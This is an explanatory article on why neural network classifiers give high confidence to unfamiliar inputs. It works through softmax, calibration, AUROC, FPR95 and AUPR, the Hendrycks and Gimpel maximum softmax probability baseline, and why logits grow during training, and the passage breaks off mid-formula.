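# Why classifiers are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and the maximum softmax probability baseline

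## Logits, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A neural network classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as airplane, bird or truck for a photograph, and gives a probability for every class. The list usually has no entry for "none of these", so an input that belongs to none of the classes still gets probabilities that add up to one, and the largest is often high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. They also found that the largest probability, though unreliable at face value, tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so a simple threshold detects many unfamiliar inputs.

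Detecting unfamiliar inputs matters wherever a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the low-stakes example of a food classifier that should reject a selfie instead of naming a dish. Hendrycks and Gimpel use the example of medical diagnosis, where a model should pass difficult cases to a human.

### From features to probabilities

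A network passes its input through a stack of layers. The activations of the last hidden layer form the feature vector $h$, a list of numbers that sums up what the earlier layers computed from the pixels or words. The final layer holds a list of weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each class $k$, and from them it computes one raw score per class, the logit:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

A toy network might have the feature vector (2, 1) and three classes with weights (1.5, 1), (0, 1) and (0.5, −1) and no offsets. Its logits are then 4, 1 and 0. The feature norm, the Euclidean length of the feature vector, is about 2.24. The logit norm, the length of the vector of logits, is about 4.12.

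The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $e^4$ is about 54.6, $e^1$ is about 2.7 and $e^0$ is 1, which gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest, 0.936, is called the classifier's confidence, though it may not measure confidence well.

Doubling the feature vector to (4, 2) keeps its direction but doubles the logits to (8, 2, 0), which raises the confidence to 0.997. Halving the original vector gives logits of (2, 0.5, 0) and a confidence of 0.736. The predicted class stays the same because multiplying all the logits by a positive number never changes which is largest.

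| Logits | Confidence | Loss if class 1 is correct | Loss if class 2 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5, 0) | 0.736 | 0.306 | 1.806 |
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 0.066 | 3.066 |
| (8, 2, 0) | 0.997 | 0.003 | 6.003 |

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged. A gap of 3 between two logits makes one class about 20 times as probable as the other, and a gap of 6 makes it about 400 times as probable. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed much of the overconfidence to the exponential in softmax, since small additions to the logits can change the output a great deal.

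The last two columns of the table show the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training usually minimises. For an input whose correct class is $y$ it is

$$L = -\log p_y$$

averaged over the training examples. It is close to zero when the correct class has a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite the standard result that, in expectation, this loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities match the true ones. But the expectation runs over inputs from the training source. The loss has no term for any other input, so nothing in it directly rewards low confidence on noise or on a selfie.

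The temperature $T$ divides all the logits before the softmax. In the table, a temperature of 2 turns the middle row into the top row, and a temperature of one half turns it into the bottom row. As $T$ grows, the probabilities approach an even split among the classes, and as it shrinks towards zero, the confidence approaches one. Guo and colleagues fitted $T$ on separate validation data after training, without changing the network's weights.

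### Four kinds of stranger

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an off-distribution input, called out-of-distribution (OOD) in the literature, comes from a different one. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier papers had not formally defined the term. They proposed a strict definition in which one distribution is OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the other has almost none. This definition covers very different kinds of input. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, from airplane to truck. Its average confidence on new CIFAR-10 images was 0.949.

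This network's average confidence on smoothed random images was 0.825, but results on noise depend heavily on the network. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, then tested it on Gaussian noise. A network for CIFAR-10 accepted 0.3% of the noise images, while a network of the same design for CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with a hundred classes, accepted 99.2%.

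An image from another dataset has real structure, but that structure differs from that of the training images. Hein and colleagues' network assigned photographs of house numbers an average confidence of 0.800.

An unseen class can also resemble the training classes. CIFAR-100 contains bottles and apples, which CIFAR-10 lacks, but the images in both datasets come from the same parent collection and have a very similar style. Zhang and colleagues call such inputs "near" and call digits, textures and scenery "far". Average confidence was 0.764 on CIFAR-100 images, lower than on the noise, so how different an input looks to a person doesn't reliably predict the classifier's confidence.

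The last case is a training image with every pixel value multiplied by a large number. A dog in the image keeps its outline and proportions, but the pixel values fall outside the range of valid images. Hein and colleagues tested a version of this with noise images, raising the multiplier until confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiplier for the CIFAR-10 network was 8.1. Such an input gets higher confidence than the average familiar photograph, so rejecting low-confidence inputs will not catch it.

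"Logit growth" has two meanings. Growth in training means that the logits get larger as optimisation continues and the weights change. Growth with distance means that a trained network, with fixed weights, produces larger logits as an input moves further from the training data.

Researchers sort these cases by what has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes absent from training, and covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label the same. Noise, house numbers and apples are all semantic shift for a CIFAR-10 classifier, because none of its classes is correct for them. The multiplied dog is covariate shift, because "dog" is still the correct label. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. Its example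 is a driving system, which may encounter a bicycle when it has no bicycle category, or familiar categories at night. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 on both axes, in content and in low-level appearance.

People disagree about what a detector should do with covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still recognise it. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that research on OOD detection tests almost exclusively on new classes, although blur, new cameras and unfamiliar breeds also make classifiers fail. Both positions seem reasonable for different uses. A detector should always reject an input under semantic shift, because every answer the classifier can give is wrong, but whether it should reject one under covariate shift depends on whether the classifier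 still gets it right.

The same problem goes by other names. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that these fields use many of the same methods and differ mainly in their tests. Open-set recognition tests typically hold out some classes of a single dataset, whereas OOD detection tests typically use a second dataset.

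### Right as a number, or right as a ranking

A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

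Detection only requires that familiar inputs score higher than unfamiliar ones, whatever the scores are. Suppose a classifier gives every familiar input a confidence of 0.99 and is right 99% of the time, and gives every input from an unseen class a confidence of 0.91. It is always wrong on the unseen classes, so its confidence there is 91 percentage points too high. It is still a perfect detector, because a threshold of 0.95 accepts every familiar input and flags every unfamiliar one.

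A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated and still fail to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Suppose half the inputs are familiar and always classified correctly, the other half come from unseen classes, and the confidence is 0.5 on all of them. Half the predictions are right, so calibration is perfect on this mixture, but the scores carry no information about which inputs are familiar. Jaeger and colleagues therefore treat calibration and ranking as independent requirements, and argue that a user who only wants a cut-off needs only the ranking. One can choose the threshold on a validation set, for example to filter out 20% of cases, without interpreting the scores as probabilities. This sets how many familiar inputs the detector rejects, but not how many unfamiliar ones it accepts, which remains unknown until they arrive.

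Dividing the logits by a temperature never changes the predicted class for an input, but with three or more classes it can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. Logits of (10, 9, 0) give a confidence of 0.731, and logits of (1.8, 0, 0) give 0.752. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.620 and 0.552, so the first input now has the higher confidence. In practice, the effect on detection seems small. Zhang and colleagues compared detection with and without a fitted temperature and found that it added at most 2.3 points on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100.

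### Scoring a detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline detector, which later papers often call maximum softmax probability (MSP), accepts an input when the classifier's confidence reaches a threshold and flags it otherwise. A high threshold flags many familiar inputs and a low one accepts many unfamiliar ones, so a single accuracy figure would depend on an arbitrary choice of threshold. It would also be misleading when one kind of input greatly outnumbers the other. Three measures have become standard, and a small invented test illustrates them.

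| Group | Confidence scores |
|---|---|
| 20 familiar inputs | twelve at 0.99, seven at 0.90, one at 0.60 |
| 5 unfamiliar inputs | 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 |

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. With 20 familiar and 5 unfamiliar inputs, there are 100 pairs. The unfamiliar input at 0.95 scores below 12 of the familiar inputs, those at 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70 score below 19 each, and the one at 0.50 scores below all 20. That makes 12 + 57 + 20 = 89 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 89%. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the pairwise chance. Zhang and colleagues measured the baseline's AUROC on a CIFAR-10 network at 88.0% for near inputs and 90.7%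 for far ones. On a CIFAR-100 network, it was 80.3% for near inputs and 77.8% for far ones.

**FPR95**, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. Accepting nineteen of the twenty familiar inputs puts the threshold at 0.90. Only one of the five unfamiliar inputs passes, with a score of 0.95, so FPR95 is 20%. The measure depends heavily on the lowest familiar scores. Accepting the twentieth familiar input as well would lower the threshold to 0.60 and admit four of the five unfamiliar inputs.

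**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar, and recall is the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts. At the threshold of 0.90, the detector accepts nineteen of the twenty familiar inputs and one of the five unfamiliar ones, so both equal 95%. With fifty unfamiliar inputs instead of five, and the same spread of scores, ten would pass and precision would drop to 66%, while AUROC and FPR95 would not change. AUPR therefore depends on how common each group is. Random scoring gives an AUPR roughly equal to the positive group's share of all inputs, here 80% if familiar inputs are the positives and 20% if unfamiliar inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore reported AUPR with each group as the positive class and included the random-scoring value beside each result.

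FPR95 causes confusion because its value depends on which group counts as positive. Liang and colleagues count familiar inputs as positive, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses almost the same wording. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as positive. Under this convention, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones, which in the invented test would be 40% instead of 20%. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two conventions without saying so. AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the groups and reversing the scores leaves every pair in the same order.

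Even under one convention, the measures can rank the same detector's results differently. In Liang and colleagues' tests of the baseline, the CIFAR-100 network had an AUROC of 84.3% and an FPR95 of 99.2% on Gaussian noise. On shrunken photographs from another dataset, Tiny ImageNet, its AUROC was worse, at 72.2%, but its FPR95 was better, at 79.2%. The noise result would occur if nearly all the noise images scored above the lowest 5% of familiar images but below most of the others. Most pairs of familiar and noise images would then be in the right order, but the detector would still admit almost every noise image.

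## The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016

Researchers knew before 2016 that an image classifier could give a probability near one to an image that shows nothing recognisable. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce pictures that a network would classify with high confidence. They had hoped that people would recognise the pictures too, but most were unrecognisable. They tested two networks, AlexNet, trained on the 1.3 million photographs and 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and LeNet, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

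The algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picked one of these images at random, altered it slightly and ran it through the network. If the network gave the altered image a higher probability for some class than it had given that class's current best, the altered image replaced it. Selection depended only on the network's output, not on whether an image resembled the training data.

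Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of encoding an image. One stored every pixel as a separate number, which produced something like television static. The other used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which produced stripes, symmetry and repeated patterns. On MNIST, both kinds reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations without looking like digits. Confidence was lower on ImageNet, where the patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations and the static reached only 21.59% after 20,000. The patterned images often contained a fragment typical of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball", with no ball.

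Nguyen and colleagues suspected that fooling images get high confidence because classifiers learn boundaries between classes. The region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that training images occupy, so an image far from any boundary may get high confidence however little it resembles the training images. They also tried retraining the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. For ImageNet, this cut the median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but for MNIST, fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference.

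### The linearity argument

In the same month, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler cause in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their main subject was adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly, in a deliberately chosen direction, so that a classifier gets them wrong. They argued that deep networks make these errors because they are too linear, whereas earlier researchers had attributed the errors to the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

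Take a single linear score $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is the list of pixel values and $w$ the list of weights. Adding a small change $\eta$ to the image gives

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

Suppose no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The score rises most if every pixel with a positive weight goes up by $\epsilon$ and every pixel with a negative weight goes down by $\epsilon$. The rise is then $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights and $n$ is the number of pixels. This rise grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

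An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every weight in $w$ has a size of 0.05 and each pixel changes by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784, or about 3.9. If $w$ is the difference between two classes' weights, this rise multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 50. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and would typically shift the score by only about 0.14.

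The same property affects predictions on inputs unlike any in the training data. A linear score changes at a constant rate in any given direction, so a linear model's predictions become more extreme as inputs move away from the data. In an early statement of this idea, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that finding a confident mistake doesn't require an evolutionary algorithm, because a point far from the data is enough, and that points with a larger norm should produce more confident predictions.

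They tested this by feeding 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to several MNIST classifiers. They counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | Noise images counted as errors | Average confidence on those errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression, which has no hidden layer | 59.8% | 70.8% |
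| Radial basis function network | 0% | none |

A maxout network is piecewise linear, because each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input. Softmax regression is linear up to the softmax and also makes confident mistakes on noise, so a model doesn't have to be deep to make them. Replacing the softmax with separate outputs reduced these mistakes, which suggests that forcing the probabilities to add up to one is part of the problem. However, most of the noise still led to confident mistakes.

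Each unit in a radial basis function network responds only to inputs near a stored point, and this network made no errors. But such units generalise poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper networks with enough of this behaviour to resist adversarial examples, the networks did badly even on their training data. The researchers saw a trade-off, because the linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

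Later work has challenged one assumption behind the argument about small changes. A piecewise linear network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. It found that they lie in different regions and that the adversarial direction crosses more region boundaries than random directions do. This refutes the assumption in its strict form, but a network can still be roughly linear along a path that crosses many boundaries. The test also concerned small steps from real images, so it provides little evidence about noise or other inputs far from the data.

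### Two tasks and one score

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, had already tested a threshold on the largest softmax probability as a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs, so the score was not new in 2016. They gave AlexNet 50,000 ordinary ImageNet images, 15,000 images from classes it had never learned and 15,000 fooling images. With the best threshold, it handled about 6,400 more of the 80,000 images correctly than with no threshold. Their own method, OpenMax, also compares an image's logits with the average logits for the predicted class, and it handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best threshold did. Bendale and Boult judged the plain threshold a "relatively weak tool" that did not solve the problem of fooling images.

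Hendrycks and Gimpel were more optimistic about the same score. They posted their paper in October 2016 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. They asked whether confidence could separate a classifier's correct answers from its mistakes, and inputs like the training data from other kinds of input. They tested both uses on images and text, but on speech they tested only the detection of unfamiliar inputs, because a transcript can be partly right.

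The procedure needs nothing beyond an ordinary classifier:

1. Train the classifier in the usual way, with no unfamiliar examples.
2. Run it on test inputs that it did not see in training, and record the confidence for each.
3. For error detection, divide these inputs into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and measure how well confidence separates the two groups.
4. For detection of off-distribution inputs, run the classifier on inputs from another source and compare their confidence with that of the familiar test inputs.

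Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUROC and AUPR for both tasks. They also offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which an AUROC of 90% or more is excellent and 50% to 60% is a fail.

The paper describes the familiar group in step 4 in two ways, as all the test inputs and as only the correctly classified ones. The published values for random scoring fit the second description. For CIFAR-100 against noise, familiar images made up 43% of the total. With 10,000 noise images, the share would be 44% if the group included only the 7,930 correctly classified test images, and 50% if it included all of them. Leaving out the misclassified images makes the task somewhat easier, because the network's confidence on them tends to be low.

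### Detecting errors

For MNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network with three layers of 256 units. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used a wide residual network, a much larger design that performed well on photographs at the time. The text classifiers were simpler. A linear model labelled IMDB film reviews positive or negative using the average of each review's word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words). Other classifiers sorted newsgroup posts and Reuters news stories by subject, and two more labelled each word with its part of speech, one in newspaper articles and the other in tweets.

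| Task | Test error | AUROC for errors | Mean confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.69% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4.96% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9% | 82% | 74% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.31% | 89% | 53% |
| Reuters stories, 6 subjects | 2.53% | 89% | 77% |
| Reuters stories, 40 subjects | 7.55% | 91% | 62% |
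| Parts of speech, *Wall Street Journal* | 3.68% | 96% | 71% |
| Parts of speech, Twitter | 12.59% | 89% | 69% |

Every AUROC is well above 50%. On images, detection gets worse as the classifier's error rate rises, but the text results don't follow this pattern closely. The error rate is 2.53% for the classifier of six Reuters subjects and 12.59% for the Twitter tagger, yet both have an AUROC of 89%.

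A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms when errors are rare. The MNIST network got about 169 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. A threshold that caught 90% of these errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct answers would flag about 152 errors and 492 correct answers, so only about a quarter of the flagged digits would be errors. False alarms like these lower the AUPR with errors as the positive class, which was 48% for MNIST, compared with 1.7% for random scoring and 100% for perfect scoring.

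Hendrycks and Gimpel took the last column of the table as evidence that softmax probabilities are misleading when read at face value. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because high confidence on wrong answers shows overconfidence only if those answers are more common than the probabilities imply. For example, a classifier that gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 inputs and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated, yet its mean confidence on the 100 errors is 90%. On inputs from unseen classes, high confidence is always overconfidence, since every answer is wrong.

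Later studies support the finding about errors. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites a 2023 result that the maximum softmax probability was still the best score for detecting errors across many datasets and networks. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested an alternative that reruns the classifier on slightly altered copies of an image, such as rotated or blurred ones, and checks whether the answer stays the same. On unaltered test sets, this method did worse on average than softmax confidence in every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 5.7 points lower, and it required 8 to 15 times as much computation.

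Their explanation starts with the gap between the two largest logits. A small change to an image can change the answer only if it moves the logits enough to close that gap. Confidence already reflects the gap, and on ordinary images, how far the logits moved added almost no information about whether the answer was right.

The ranking reversed when the researchers attacked the classifier. At a small attack strength, the consistency check separated normal images from adversarial ones with an AUROC of 83%, compared with 37% for confidence. A value below 50% means the adversarial images tended to get higher confidence than the normal ones.

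Confidence can also fail without an attacker. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that confidence is a single number computed from the feature vector, so to a first approximation it cannot reveal a change in the features that leaves that number the same. An input with unusual features can therefore get the same confidence as an ordinary one.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

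For the second task, Hendrycks and Gimpel gave each classifier inputs unlike its training data. The CIFAR networks received random noise and photographs from SUN, a collection of scenes in 397 categories. The MNIST network received handwritten characters from Omniglot, printed letters from notMNIST, shrunken black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs and two kinds of noise. The newsgroup and Reuters classifiers received documents on subjects held out of training. The table gives some of the results.

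| Trained on | Tested against | AUROC | Mean confidence on the unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Omniglot characters | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST letters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| IMDB film reviews | Customer reviews of products | 95% | 62% |
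| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 other subjects | 95% | 47% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

The MNIST network's result on Gaussian noise shows that a poor probability can still be a useful score. The network gave noise an average confidence of 91%, although no digit was present. Yet when a correctly classified digit and a noise image were chosen at random, the digit had the higher confidence nine times out of ten.

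Detection depends just as much on the network's confidence on familiar inputs. Both CIFAR networks had an average confidence of 77% on noise, but the AUROC was 97% for CIFAR-10 and only 88% for CIFAR-100. This is probably because a network choosing among a hundred classes is less confident on its own images, so their scores are closer to those of noise.

Hendrycks and Gimpel write that the mean confidences on unfamiliar images are above 75%, but four of the twelve rows in the published table fall below that. The lowest is 56%, for CIFAR-100 against scenes. The remark dates from the first version of the paper, where only one row was an exception. Between the versions, they replaced the CIFAR network with one of the same type but twice as wide, and trained it for 50 passes through the data instead of 31.

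This changed the results on noise far more than the accuracy. The CIFAR-10 test error fell only from 5.77% to 4.96%, but average confidence on Gaussian noise fell from 98% to 77%, and the AUROC rose from 84% to 97%. On SUN scenes, the AUROC rose only from 94% to 95%. A single figure for confidence on noise therefore reflects the particular network as much as classifiers in general.

The first version also reported a case in which another score worked better than the largest probability. This score measured how far the whole set of probabilities was from an even split, and it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against noise from 84% to 93%. In the final version, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported only that the two scores gave highly correlated results.

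The weakest result was an AUROC of 61% for newspaper text against weblogs, the pair that differed least. Weblogs are close to newspaper prose in style, and the tagger scores one word at a time. Nouns are tagged as nouns in both, so the shift is mostly covariate, and a mean confidence of 93% may be reasonable if most of the tags are right. Product reviews are also largely covariate shift for a classifier of film reviews, since they too are positive or negative, but there the AUROC was 95%. The experiments mix both kinds of shift, and the paper doesn't report how often the classifiers were right on the shifted text, so the results don't show how many of the flagged inputs the classifiers got wrong.

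Hendrycks and Gimpel changed the method for speech. They trained a recurrent network, which processes a recording step by step, to output the sequence of speech sounds in recordings from TIMIT, a collection of spoken English. This kind of recogniser can also output a blank symbol, meaning "no new sound here", and it predicts the blank with high confidence at most time steps, whatever the recording contains. They therefore removed the blank's logit and computed the softmax over the sounds alone.

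With this change, confidence separated clean recordings from ones with added background noise with an AUROC between 98% and 100% for all eight kinds of noise, which included a restaurant and a passing train. Listeners could still hear the speakers clearly, but the recogniser's edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct its output) more than doubled. On Chinese speech, the AUROC was 85%.

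### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a detector, the abnormality module, to beat their own baseline, partly to encourage others to try. It requires two rounds of training. In the first, the classifier learns its usual task together with a decoder, an extra set of layers trained to reconstruct the input from the network's internal activations. This round uses only normal training data.

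Hendrycks and Gimpel then freeze these layers and train a second scorer on top. They train it on clean inputs and deliberately distorted ones to output how normal an input is. The scorer's features include the squared difference between the input and the decoder's reconstruction. A network that has learned to reconstruct clean speech should reconstruct unusual sounds less well, so this difference can help the scorer detect them even when the classifier's confidence hardly changes.

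Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the module on TIMIT with a different recogniser, a fully connected network that takes eleven short frames of sound and classifies the speech sound in the middle one. The scorer's distorted training examples contained only artificial white, brown and pink noise, while the test used the recorded background noises and the Chinese speech.

| Tested against | Baseline AUROC | Abnormality module AUROC |
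|---|---|---|
| Restaurant noise | 68% | 95% |
| Car noise | 70% | 98% |
| Airport noise | 75% | 100% |
| Babble of voices | 94% | 100% |
| Chinese speech | 79% | 90% |
| Average of all nine tests | 80% | 97% |

The baseline did much worse here than with the recurrent recogniser, although the background noises came from the same collection at the same volume. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the distortions barely affecting the second network, which misclassified 29.69% of frames in clean speech and 30.43% on average in distorted speech. Confidence falls when the classifier has trouble choosing a class, so noise that added little difficulty did little to lower it.

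The explanation fits the average but doesn't account for the variation between types of noise. The AUROC was 94% for babble and 68% for restaurant noise. The paper doesn't give an error rate for each noise, so we can't check whether the network made more errors on babble.

Whether the baseline failed on this task depends on what the detector is for. If it should flag inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong, there was little reason to flag recordings that the network classified almost as well as clean ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the other view, that detecting unusual inputs may matter in practice even when the network classifies them well.

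On MNIST, the module raised the average AUROC from 93% to 100% after training on blurred, rotated or noisy digits. The comparison somewhat favors the module, which learns from examples of abnormal inputs while the baseline uses none. The module also needs a decoder and a second round of training, whereas the baseline works on any classifier that outputs probabilities.

Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended that later researchers test new detectors on several kinds of data and compare them with confidence scores from their own classifiers, without trying to match the published figures. Researchers still use the baseline for comparison. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant diseases, compares every other method with it. The survey by Salehi and colleagues describes some later detectors that keep the score and change only how the classifier learns.

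### What the paper left unexplained

The exponential in the softmax, which the paper gives as the main cause of high confidence, can only be part of the explanation. For a ten-class network to give a confidence of 0.91, with the other nine classes equally likely, the largest logit must exceed the others by about 4.5. The exponential turns that gap into high confidence, but it doesn't explain why random noise produces such a large gap in a network trained only on digits.

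Answering that would require measuring the logits, and Hendrycks and Gimpel did not report their size on familiar or unfamiliar inputs. They came closest in an appendix, where they tried to estimate the probability that an answer is correct by passing the largest logit through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between zero and one. Unlike softmax confidence, which is always at least 50% in a two-class model, this estimate can fall to zero.

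They scored the estimate $c$ by averaging over all answers, counting $2c - 1$ for each correct answer and $1 - 2c$ for each wrong one. A confident correct answer adds close to one, a confident wrong answer subtracts close to one, and an estimate of 0.5 adds zero. The scores were 97% for MNIST, 88% for CIFAR-10, 74% for Twitter and 67% for IMDB. With the same error rates, setting $c$ to 1 for every answer would score about 97%, 89%, 73% and 73%, so by this measure the estimate was no real improvement.

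Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that an estimate that is always certain could score well when the classifier is accurate, so they added a second measure that gives such an estimate no credit. It combines the share of doubted answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are doubted. Their own estimate scored between 24% and 29% on this measure, which they said left wide room for improvement.

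The experiments also left out inputs designed to get high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel dealt with adversarial images in a separate paper, and they did not test the baseline on fooling images like those of Nguyen and colleagues. The evolutionary search that produces fooling images raises the same confidence score that the baseline checks, so a fooling image with a confidence of 99.99% would pass almost any threshold.

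The paper also showed across many datasets that unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower confidence than correctly classified familiar ones, but it did not explain this, its main positive result. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument even implies that confidence should rise as inputs get far from the data. Researchers began to propose detailed explanations only several years later.

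## Why logits grow during training, 2017 to 2026

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as logits grow, even after a network classifies every training example correctly. In the three-class example from the first section, doubling the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0) left the prediction unchanged but cut the loss on a correct answer from 0.066 to 0.003.

Mistakes limit this growth, because the loss on a wrong answer rises as the logits grow. Suppose a network gives the same logits to 100 examples and so predicts class 1 for all of them, but five belong to class 2. The average loss is 0.381 with logits of (2, 0.5, 0), 0.216 with (4, 1, 0) and 0.303 with (8, 2, 0), so the middle set is best. If all 100 belong to class 1, the largest set is best, and scaling it up would lower the loss further.

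Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if a classifier makes no mistakes on a set of examples, multiplying all its logits by an ever larger common factor keeps lowering the loss. If it makes at least one mistake, the loss is lowest at a single finite factor. Large networks often make no mistakes on their training data but some on new data, so training favours larger logits than would minimise the loss on new data.

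### One weight and one example

The simplest case has two classes, A and B, and a single weight $w$. For an input $x$, the logit for A minus the logit for B is $wx$, so the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-wx})$. The only training example is at $x = 1$ and belongs to A, so the loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$, which falls towards zero as $w$ increases but never reaches a minimum.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weight moves at a rate equal to the downward slope of the loss:

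$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{w}}$$

Rearranging gives $(1+e^w)\,dw = dt$. Integrating from $w = 0$ at time zero gives

$$w + e^{w} = t + 1$$

Once $w$ is large, $e^w$ is much larger than $w$, so $w$ grows roughly like $\log t$. The table covers the training example and an unfamiliar point at $x = 0.3$.

| Training time $t$ | Weight $w$ | Confidence at $x = 1$ | Confidence at $x = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
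| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.999 | 0.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.999999 | 0.98 |

Between the last two rows, the classifier learned nothing about the unfamiliar point. Its confidence there rose because the same weight multiplies both inputs.

Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, stops this growth. At a typical strength of 0.0005, the weight in this example settles at about 5.83, and the unfamiliar point still gets a confidence of 0.85.

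### Separable data in general

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that logarithmic growth is the general rule for linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that some weight vector classifies without error. With two classes, one can flip the sign of every input in the second class, so that a positive score $w \cdot x_n$ always means a correct answer. After $t$ small steps of gradient descent, the weights are

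$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

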